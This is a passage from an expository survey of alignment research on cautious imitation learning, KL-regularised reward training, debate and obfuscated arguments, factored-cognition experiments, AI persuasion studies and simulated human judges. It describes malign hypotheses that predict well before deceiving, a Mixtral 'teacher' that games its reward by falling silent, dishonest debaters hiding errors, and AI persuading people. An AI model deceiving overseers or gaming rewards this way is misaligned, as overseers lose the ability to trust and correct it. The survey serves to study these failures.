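If X is correct, Hugh rejects 30% of such plans. The imitator rejects 30% without asking, and Hugh rejects 30% of the 60% he sees, so the total is 48%, or 1.6 times Hugh's own rate. In general, if the correct model is on the plausible list and the probability of asking is θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as if Hugh decided alone. At a single decision, the imitator can therefore at most double the probability of a mistake, and it never does something that Hugh would certainly not do.

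This rule also handles the earlier example, in which a malign hypothesis with 97% of the weight predicted approval of an irreversible action and the honest hypothesis predicted rejection. With α at 0.01, both hypotheses count as plausible. The lowest probability that either one assigns is 0 for both approval and rejection, so the imitator is certain to ask Hugh.

### The guarantees and their size

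Let *w* be the prior weight of the correct model. The probability that the imitator ever drops this model from the plausible list is at most α/*w*. If *w* is 1% and α is 0.01%, this probability is at most 1%.

A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but also makes it ask more questions. If there are *n* possible actions, the expected total of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

*n*(24/*w* + 12) / α³.

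Because this total is finite, the imitator asks less and less often, although it may never stop completely. With two actions and the same values of *w* and α, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵. Each decision with an even chance of asking adds 1/8 to the total, so the bound would allow about 4 × 10¹⁶ such decisions, which would take more than a billion years at one per second.

The bound on asking also matters for safety, because the factors of 1 + θ multiply from one decision to the next and an imitator that kept asking could drift far from Hugh's behaviour. Cohen and his co-authors used the bound to derive an upper limit on the probability of any bad event that Hugh would be unlikely to cause. If Hugh would cause the event with probability *p*, the limit falls towards zero as *p* does, but only about as fast as 1/(log(1/*p*))³. Reducing *p* from one in a million to one in a trillion therefore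 lowers the limit by a factor of about eight. The limit also grows as the imitator makes more decisions.

The paper calls the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and leaves open whether it can be improved. It suggests letting the demonstrator make all the early decisions, which would usually give the correct model much more weight before the imitator takes over.

In their one small simulation, the imitator asked far fewer questions than the bound allows. An employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator has about half a million models of this employee, one of which is exactly right. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which involved a client. The imitator asked the employee an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit.

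### Kosoy's comparison and the problem of traps

The authors announced their work in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that a trained system may acquire aims of its own. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, replied that she had already used the same method in *delegative reinforcement learning*. In her version, a system that learns from rewards leaves a decision to a human adviser when it is unsure what is safe.

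In reply, Cohen asked about traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. He wanted to know whether anything limits how often Kosoy's agent falls into a trap if the adviser falls into it one time in a billion. Kosoy agreed that her theorem set no limit, because it assumed that the adviser never takes an unsafe action. She thought it would be straightforward to allow unsafe actions that are much rarer than the adviser's best actions, and a related paper of hers already used a weaker assumption.

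Cohen wanted to bound the ratio of the agent's risk of making a mistake to the adviser's, even if the programmers have no idea how rare the mistake is. Kosoy could relate the two risks but could not bound their ratio. She explained that her agent needs stronger assumptions than an imitator because it has to perform nearly as well as possible, while the adviser does not. She also pointed out that Cohen's method has a parameter of its own, α. He answered that choosing α only requires a guess about the prior weight of the correct model, whereas her approach would require guesses about possibly infinitely many traps.

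Cohen's imitator at most doubles the risk of the one-in-a-billion trap at any single decision, so the risk stays very small, but only the weaker limit on bad events applies over a long series of decisions.

### The number of questions

Christiano doubted that the imitator could ask enough questions in practice. Suppose each of a million false models predicts Hugh correctly on all but one decision, and nobody knows which decision that is. The imitator may have to ask a million questions, because whenever one model disagrees with the rest, it might be the one that is right. The number of questions can thus grow in proportion to 1/*w*, and Christiano thought a realistic *w* was probably below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion.

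Cohen replied that he expected at least half of the leading false models to mispredict each early observation, so the list would shrink quickly until only models that predict well on purpose remained. The number of further questions would depend on the combined weight of these remaining models relative to the correct model's.

Kosoy sketched an algorithm that behaves this way for a person who answers yes or no and is perfectly predictable. Let ε be an upper limit on the prior weight of all malign hypotheses together, and let δ be a lower limit on the weight of the correct one. The predictor answers only if its remaining hypotheses are unanimous, or if one answer leads by more than ε, which is too large a lead for the malign hypotheses to have created. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly

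log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, this comes to about a thousand questions.

Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for a predictable person, but he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a model of Hugh takes a trillion bits, a malign model 100 bits shorter would hardly be surprising. Cohen's best guess was that the malign model would be longer, because it has to compute both the truth and when to output something false. Christiano objected that an indirect description of a person may be shorter than a direct one. The theorem doesn't determine which model is shorter.

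Christiano also worried that pausing could be dangerous in itself if many AI systems stopped to ask at the same moment.

### Where a real predictor falls outside the theorem

The guarantee covers malign hypotheses and learned vulnerabilities if a correct model of Hugh is on the list. It doesn't cover inherited vulnerabilities, because the correct model shares them. When the other plausible models make the same prediction as the correct one, the imitator approves a manipulative plan without querying Hugh.

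Cohen and his co-authors acknowledge that the list will often contain no exactly correct model, because a computer model of a person always differs somewhat from the person. Reflective approval makes this harder. If the imitator asks Hugh how he would rate a plan after a week's thought, Hugh can either spend the week thinking or guess, and if he guesses, the imitator learns to predict his guesses.

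The limit on bad events also assumes that an action has the same consequences whoever chooses it. A commenter noted that Hugh entering a rating is physically different from a machine entering it, a difference an attacker might exploit. Arthur's searches cause another difficulty, because every candidate plan needs a rating and each rating counts as a decision. If Arthur considers a billion plans, the limit has to cover a billion decisions.

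The theorem also applies poorly to neural networks. Evan Hubinger pointed out that gradient descent finds one working network, not a ranked list of alternatives. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger expected networks trained by the same process to behave very similarly, in which case they might all make the same mistake and never trigger a question. Cohen agreed that such errors were possible and said he claimed only to have solved the problem in theory, for ideal reasoning.

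Amplification and distillation would repeat the imitation many times. Cohen thought the bounds for each round could be chained together but would grow.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a broader case for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that a very advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments that it might, including Christiano's malign-prior argument and deceptive alignment. Their argument about likelihood is informal and doesn't extend the theorem.

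### Staying close to a predicted person

Imitation alone limits a system to roughly what people can do, so developers often train a language model further with rewards, while penalising it for moving too far from a *base policy*, usually the original model that predicts human text. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability of an action and the base policy's, averaged over the actions the new policy takes. If the new policy is certain to take an action that the base policy takes one time in a million, the divergence is about 20 bits. If the base policy would never take the action, the divergence is infinite.

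The base policy is only a prediction of Hugh, so this penalty is less reassuring than one measured against Hugh himself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed how much the difference matters. Suppose Hugh would never press a certain button, but the predictor has too little data on him to rule it out and gives pressing it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy identical to the predictor then has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from Hugh. A quantilizer that takes the predictor as its trusted distribution and keeps the top 1% has the same weakness, and may press the button 10% of the time.

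The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that weighs every program by its length. Let *U* be the reward that the new policy maximises, and let *E* be an event that has never happened before. Once *E* happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward, whose divergence from the predictor over the rest of its life is at most about

K(*U*) + K(*E*) + K(*c*) + *d* bits,

where K is again the length of the shortest description. The number *c* specifies how high a reward the policy should reach, and *d* is a small constant.

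The proof adds an instruction to each model of Hugh: "Once *E* happens, do whatever earns the most reward." Suppose this takes 60 bits. The altered model starts with 2⁻⁶⁰ of the original's weight and makes exactly the same predictions until *E* happens, so earlier data cannot lower its share. When *E* happens, the predictor must still give that share to the reward-seeking behaviour. A policy that switches to this behaviour incurs a total penalty of about 60 bits, however long it continues. Over a million decisions, that is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per decision.

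More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest unprecedented events occur and stop being unprecedented, so the simplest one left takes longer to describe. But the authors prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

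This attack resembles the one from malign hypotheses but doesn't require a malign hypothesis. It only requires the predictor to be uncertain about what Hugh would do in a new situation, which the search for reward then exploits. The theorem proves that a nearly optimal policy exists close to the predictor, but not that training would find it. Whether such a policy would be harmful depends on the reward. The authors assume, as other work suggests, that nearly maximal reward is a bad sign.

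### The silent teacher

Cohen and his co-authors tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that predicts text. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were, as judged by a separate program. Mixtral also served as the base policy, and the agent had a total divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

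With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, silence was the predictable continuation and used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only some of the time.

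A behaviour that uses 10 nats of the budget has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the base policy. The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral predicts. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

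GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of conversations. It chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to move a predictor into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. The test was narrow, with one reward and seven training runs, one of which the authors discarded because the agent had learned too little. The authors say the experiment doesn't confirm their claim that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple, because silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward. They also say current systems are too weak to fail exactly as the theorem describes.

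Their remedy is to use the 2021 imitator as the base policy, which they describe as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as the correct model of Hugh is on its plausible list, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than Hugh does. A policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from Hugh, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of Hugh.

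The remedy addresses a search that exploits the predictor's ignorance, but it depends on the same list of models. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, even approximately. A group of trained networks might replace the list, but the authors are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. The authors expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not optimal performance.

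### Errors that nobody can locate

Asking Hugh for help is useful only if he can answer. Amplification and debate are meant for questions too hard for him. On AXRP, Beth Barnes described debate as an alternative to handing out every sub-task in a tree. Two models each propose an answer and criticise the other's, so a judge needs to follow only one line of disagreement. For example, if one AI writes a large piece of software and another claims that it contains a bug, they may narrow the dispute to which version of a library the software uses, which a person can check quickly.

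A dishonest debater can prevent this narrowing from reaching the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal mistake that neither side can find. They had no solution and thought the problem might limit both debate and amplification.

Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. One range does, but the opponent doesn't know which. The dishonest debater then divides whichever range the opponent challenges into ten again. An opponent who guesses has a one in a million chance of choosing the range that contains the factor six times in a row.

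The judge can't reject every argument of this form. If the number were prime, an honest debater could divide the factors in the same way, and all ten claims would be true.

The same thing could happen in Hugh's simulated deliberation even if no copy of him is corrupted. A distilled model that can't find factors might return "none found" for each of ten ranges. A copy of Hugh could then combine the ten results correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

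Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out every step in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impossible, because an argument that is short in a form an AI can check may be far too long in a form a person can check. If the translation squared the number of steps, for example, a billion steps would become a billion billion.

### Prover-estimator debate

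*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a debate in which Alice, the prover, defends an answer and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part of her argument is to be true. Bob is the critic, but he doesn't have to find the error.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
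3. Bob gives a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims, which implies a new probability for the whole claim. On average, Alice gains if this differs from his earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs the other way.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

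In the false prime example, Bob says the number is certainly not prime and exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. His answers are consistent, because one false subclaim makes the whole claim false. To profit, Alice has to pick a subclaim where he is badly wrong. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only slightly too low.

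The theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of rounds after the first, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts.

- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the correct answers to all the subclaims and her argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. He needs more computation than Alice, but the theorem limits how much more.

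If ρ is 4 and *d* is 5, an honest Alice earns at least 1/4,096. If she is right only half the time, Bob can limit her to about half of that. When the conditions hold, training that reaches the right equilibrium therefore produces an Alice who answers nearly all questions correctly. To reach that equilibrium, trainers have to let Bob adapt to each change in Alice's strategy before changing it again.

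### Stable and fragile arguments

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, when each subclaim has probability ε of being wrong, the errors overturn the conclusion with probability at most ρε, even if they are coordinated in the worst way. The value of ρ depends on how the parts of the argument support the conclusion.

Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails if two of those eight are wrong. If a random pair of the eight is wrong, each of them has only a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the claim always fails, so ρ is 4. Now suppose an argument needs all 12 of its steps. If one random step is wrong, each step has a 1/12 chance of being wrong, but the argument always fails, so ρ is 12.

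With five rounds, trainers would need on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to get a useful signal about arguments like the drug claim, and on the order of 12⁵, or about 250,000, for the chain.

Bob can still defeat a false argument when it is fragile, so the soundness guarantee doesn't depend on stability. But a correct argument may also lose if it is fragile. Arthur might then reject a good plan because nobody could find a less fragile argument for it. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which tend to be fragile, and debate for claims based on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

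The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because that version defined stability through the conditional probabilities of subclaims. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake and joined as authors. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### What the debate theorem leaves open

The theorem covers an AI that hides a mistake by dividing an argument cleverly, but the Bob who catches it may need a lot of computation. The amount grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round, and for 12 subclaims this factor alone is about 69 billion. The paper therefore assumes that *q* is small and fixed. The proof also uses the true answers to build Bob, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give trainers a way to construct him, and they would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

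One reader admired the mathematics but did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that divide up tasks. The reader was more excited about experiments.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions used in training. If Alice is right 99.9% of the time, she still gives about a thousand wrong answers per million questions, and the theorem does not rule out errors on irreversible decisions. If Arthur's search favours plans that Alice wrongly defends, her errors will be more common among the plans that are carried out.

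The theorem also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct. As in meta-execution, the person answers only a small question, which may leave less room for manipulation. But if Hugh systematically misjudges some small questions, Alice earns her reward by agreeing with him. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors list systematic human errors as an unsolved problem, along with the possibility that debaters could hide information in the wording of subclaims.

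## Experiments with people

The debate theorem assumes that a person answers the last small question correctly. Meta-execution assumes that people still judge well when each sees only a fragment, and that a short message rarely corrupts them. Experiments can test these assumptions about people, which no proof can establish.

### Passing work from person to person

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments on *factored cognition*, the idea that a group can solve a hard problem by dividing it into pieces that make sense on their own. Volunteers stood in for the many copies of Hugh, the overseer.

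Ought (2018) reported on seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In nearly all sessions, the group worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds for their part of a question and could hand sub-questions to others. One person needs 5 to 10 minutes for such a question, but the group needed at least an hour or two, so it finished only a few.

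Ought hesitated to draw conclusions, but said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, though it doubted the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem. It also came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write to limiting their time, because the 90-second limit made people frantic.

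In a second set of experiments, people worked in relay, without sub-questions. For *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, 103 programmers volunteered to work on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that call for a short computer program. The first player had ten minutes to read the problem, make notes in a shared document and start writing code. Each later player took over the notes and the code for another ten minutes. The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

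This result is less damning than it sounds, because many chains ended before one uninterrupted person would have finished. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the relays spent an average of 72. Only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people, so the other 15 got 50 minutes at most.

The longest chain is stronger evidence of a real difficulty. Forty-one players worked on one problem for nearly seven hours, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end because no player could find it in their ten minutes. Some other chains went much better. Players solved one problem by quickly building on each other's work, and on another they came within 0.00000001 of the right answer.

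One player remembered opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. They made the most progress when somebody had left a job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient than working alone when the players are inexperienced. They had not compared the two rigorously, and players might have improved with practice. Goldhaber later said the experiment had not been particularly informative, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the failures.

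The relay is also weak evidence about security. Nobody was trying to mislead the players, and a group that can't solve a puzzle might still be hard to fool.

### Judging an argument in pieces

In 2019 Ought switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of other people's answers, partly because checking an answer, such as a completed Sudoku, is often easier than producing it. Evaluation is also closer to what Arthur, the approval-directed agent, needs, which is a rating of an existing plan.

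Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge has to decide what a music critic thought of an album. The judge can read at most 650 characters, so they never see the whole review. Two experts have read it, and each proposes an answer. One expert is honest, and the other tries to make the judge accept a wrong answer. Both can quote the review but can't falsify quotations. The judge may ask up to six questions. Each question starts a new game, in which a different judge decides which expert has answered it honestly.

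This experiment is the closest of Ought's to a test of security, because the malicious expert is trying to deceive people who see only fragments. After several months, Ought had not shown that the honest expert wins reliably. It had hoped that good strategies for asking questions would emerge from play, but they didn't. Judges also made avoidable mistakes that let the malicious expert win, so Ought planned to give each sub-task to several people and let them vote. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question.

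Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design, in which the experts wrote out the whole argument in advance. One expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined each step. Judges saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. As a group, the judges accepted a claim only if they accepted every step.

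The analysis covers 49 of these arguments, 25 of them for false claims, and 2,722 individual judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judging arguments with subclaims, which averaged about four steps, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones.

Those figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. The rule took close to the lowest estimate that any judge gave for each step. With a more ordinary rule, which took an estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest and required it to exceed 50%, only 60% of the claims that the group accepted were true. Judges disagreed so widely about the same step that small changes in the rule greatly changed the results. Ought called the method brittle in its current form, but thought the experiment had shown that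 it can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones.

Many of the mistakes came from the division. One expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists, and quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids angry at their parents". Other parts of the review made clear that the characters were older, and that one had finished college. Anybody who read the whole review would have noticed the error, but the evidence was spread too thinly to fit into a short rebuttal. The expert writing the rebuttal could know exactly what was wrong and still have no quotation that proved it, whereas in an obfuscated argument neither side can locate the error.

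Ought hoped that deeper trees with simpler steps would help, but each judge would also have to be much more reliable. Suppose judges accept a sound step 80% of the time, independently. They would then accept a sound four-step argument 41% of the time. If every claim rests on three subclaims, a tree three levels deeper has 121 steps, and judges would have to accept each sound step about 99.3% of the time to reach the same 41%. Voting could provide some of that reliability, but not on steps where most judges make the same mistake.

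### The dispute over problem factorisation

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that everyday work had already shown how badly people divide up intellectual work. He described HCH, the idealised tree of consultations, as an infinite bureaucracy. He warned that he was deliberately giving his least charitable intuitions and his considered opinion was usually kinder.

In one of his examples, a business owner asks a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but he expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to get a much better one. He had seen the same difference between product designers who could write code and those who had to explain their ideas to an engineer. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he thought they had found no general solution.

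He used these examples to predict the outcome of experiments called *sandwiching*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) describes a version in which people without expertise try to get a capable but untrustworthy AI to do a task reliably. They can't consult experts, who only judge the result at the end. A commenter objected that sandwiching can test any method of getting good work out of such an AI, including methods that don't divide the task.

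Wentworth also cited the relay. A participant had told him the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. That account may well fit some of the chains, but it doesn't fit the problem that players solved by building on each other's work, or the player who found self-contained jobs useful.

Rohin Shah, who was more hopeful about dividing problems, predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it. He guessed that one hard problem would take more than 50 times as long in relay as it would take him alone, and so need about 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible. Since both sides could have expected the failure, it is weak evidence for either.

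Shah gave several reasons why copies of a model might do better than employees. He hoped the copies would just try to do the task, without the other motives people bring to work. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas designers could teach an elaborate procedure to one model and then copy it. There could also be far more copies than workers in any workforce. After 100 rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each, the model approximates a group of 2¹⁰⁰ members.

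Wentworth accepted the argument about procedures, but he answered that if the whole approach depends on it, it should be central to the proposals, and researchers should already be testing such procedures on people. He was unmoved by the numbers, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he doubted that companies are a good guide to it. Economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of organisations to conflicting interests among their members, and copies of one person would have few such conflicts. Wentworth replied that even people who share a goal struggle to work out which part of a joint effort caused its success or failure. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people whose goals were mostly aligned, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

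Another participant supported him with the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, yet spent hours every week negotiating rules. They saved most of that time by letting everyone do as they liked and pay the house a fee for each unit of infection risk. Dai answered that a tree with unlimited free labour could handle long negotiations, so the example didn't explain why such a tree would fail.

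Wentworth's strongest point is that a safety method that relies on dividing up work needs nearly every problem to divide well, including the problem of deciding how to divide. Factories and markets divide many kinds of work successfully, but his examples make it hard to assume that nearly every problem can be divided this well. The examples are weaker evidence about whether a group can judge a finished plan, which Ought's film-review experiment tested more directly. Wentworth expected that a society of his own copies would do fine, mainly because they would work in small teams and refuse to form a hierarchy.

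Ought later built Elicit, an AI research assistant whose design relies on supervising the steps of its reasoning.

### Persuading people in conversation

Christiano's argument for meta-execution also assumes that simple questions seldom corrupt a careful person, and he guessed that 100 million random questions would contain no successful attack. Nobody in Ought's experiments searched for questions that could corrupt a person. Persuasion research offers indirect evidence by measuring how much ordinary people change their minds when someone skilled tries to persuade them.

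*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of human and AI persuaders. The researchers, from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four studies, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

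The human persuaders included crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for a second study, after spending eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

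| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Crowd workers who did best in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave about 7 pence more.

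The last row of the table is the most relevant to meta-execution. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and delayed its replies to about 92 seconds, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This supports the idea that restricting what a person reads reduces the room for manipulation. But the restricted AI still moved people by nearly ten points while writing only about 350 words in an average conversation. So a series of short messages can still persuade one reader, although meta-execution would send the messages to different copies. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much either matters alone.

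The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. How much people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false. If Hugh judged plans this way, an accurate predictor would have the same weakness, and a search for high ratings could exploit it by padding a plan's description with claims.

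When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three studies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation in the fourth study. Fading would matter less for Arthur, who acts without waiting to see whether Hugh changes his mind back. If one plan deserves 65 and another 60, a temporary shift of 13 points in favour of the second would make Arthur choose it.

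However, the participants were in a different position from an overseer. Nobody had warned them that their partner might be hostile, trained them to resist, or given them an AI to check the partner's claims. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so someone who changed their mind had not necessarily made a mistake. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, 5.4 points instead of 7.0, but knowing about an issue does not mean being on guard. The results are also averages from ordinary conversations, while Christiano's estimate concerns rare inputs that make a careful person fail completely. The experiment shows that untrained people are easy to influence a little, but not how hard it is to corrupt a trained overseer.

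In 2016 Christiano proposed a more direct test of security amplification. The experimenters choose an idea, and a group of people has to make decisions by meta-execution without any of them encountering it. The idea could be harmless, as long as the group treats it as dangerous. Adding an adversary who tries to expose the group to the idea would make the test harder, and the number of attempts the adversary needed would give a rough measure of the group's security. Even a clear success would cover only an idea chosen in advance, whereas meta-execution has to protect Hugh from ideas that nobody has identified. None of Ought's experiments described here took this form. Ought's 650-character limit controlled how much a judge could read, but a judge could still encounter any idea that fitted within it.

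## Experiments with learned models of human judgement

In Ought's experiments and the persuasion studies, people gave their own verdicts. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, would usually have only a forecast of what Hugh, the overseer, would say. That forecast can be wrong because the model has too little information about Hugh, or because Arthur's search for high ratings selects plans whose ratings the model overestimates. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately.

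### Simulating a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would.

The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The simulations matched the participants' original answers 69% of the time, while the participants' own second answers matched 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's best-known figure, 85%. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political views scored 71% on the same scale, so most of the 85% did not depend on the interview.

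A later revision of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds participants' answers to other survey questions. Its simulations matched about 73% of answers, compared with about 80% for the participants themselves. The interviews contained a direct answer to about one question in ten and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A question about Hugh's opinion of an unfamiliar plan is more likely to resemble the remaining questions, on which the interviews offer little help.

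The simulations did much worse at predicting choices in five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21 on average. The simulations were wrong by 0.27 to 0.29, no better than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everybody. Interviews and survey answers didn't reduce the error. The simulated people stayed too close to the choice that would earn a rational player the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal what people say they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

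### What the accuracy figures measure

In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in total, on 1,784 of these people and their twins.

They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in line with the people's, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

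| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers therefore helped the model rank people, but hardly brought its answers closer to the people's own. The correlation was lower still for political questions, questions with a socially desirable answer, and positive or negative evaluations, a category that would include approval ratings.

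The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers varied less than people's and relied heavily on demographic stereotypes. They gave more favorable answers than their human counterparts about algorithms that make hiring decisions, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A predictor with the same bias would predict Hugh's approval of some automated schemes that he would reject.

The twins were also too rational. For example, they did not reproduce two well-known effects in which adding an option changes how people choose between the others. In a newly designed experiment, they didn't show people's tendency to stick with a default option, but they showed it strongly in a famous published experiment that was probably described in the model's training data. An accurate predictor would reproduce Hugh's weaknesses, but these models are not accurate enough to reproduce all of them,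 and they make other errors instead.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a model can score well while capturing little about the individual. It splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from that average. Suppose people on average rate a plan 62 and Hugh rates it 40. A model that predicts 62 for everybody gets the average exactly right but misses Hugh's 22-point deviation.

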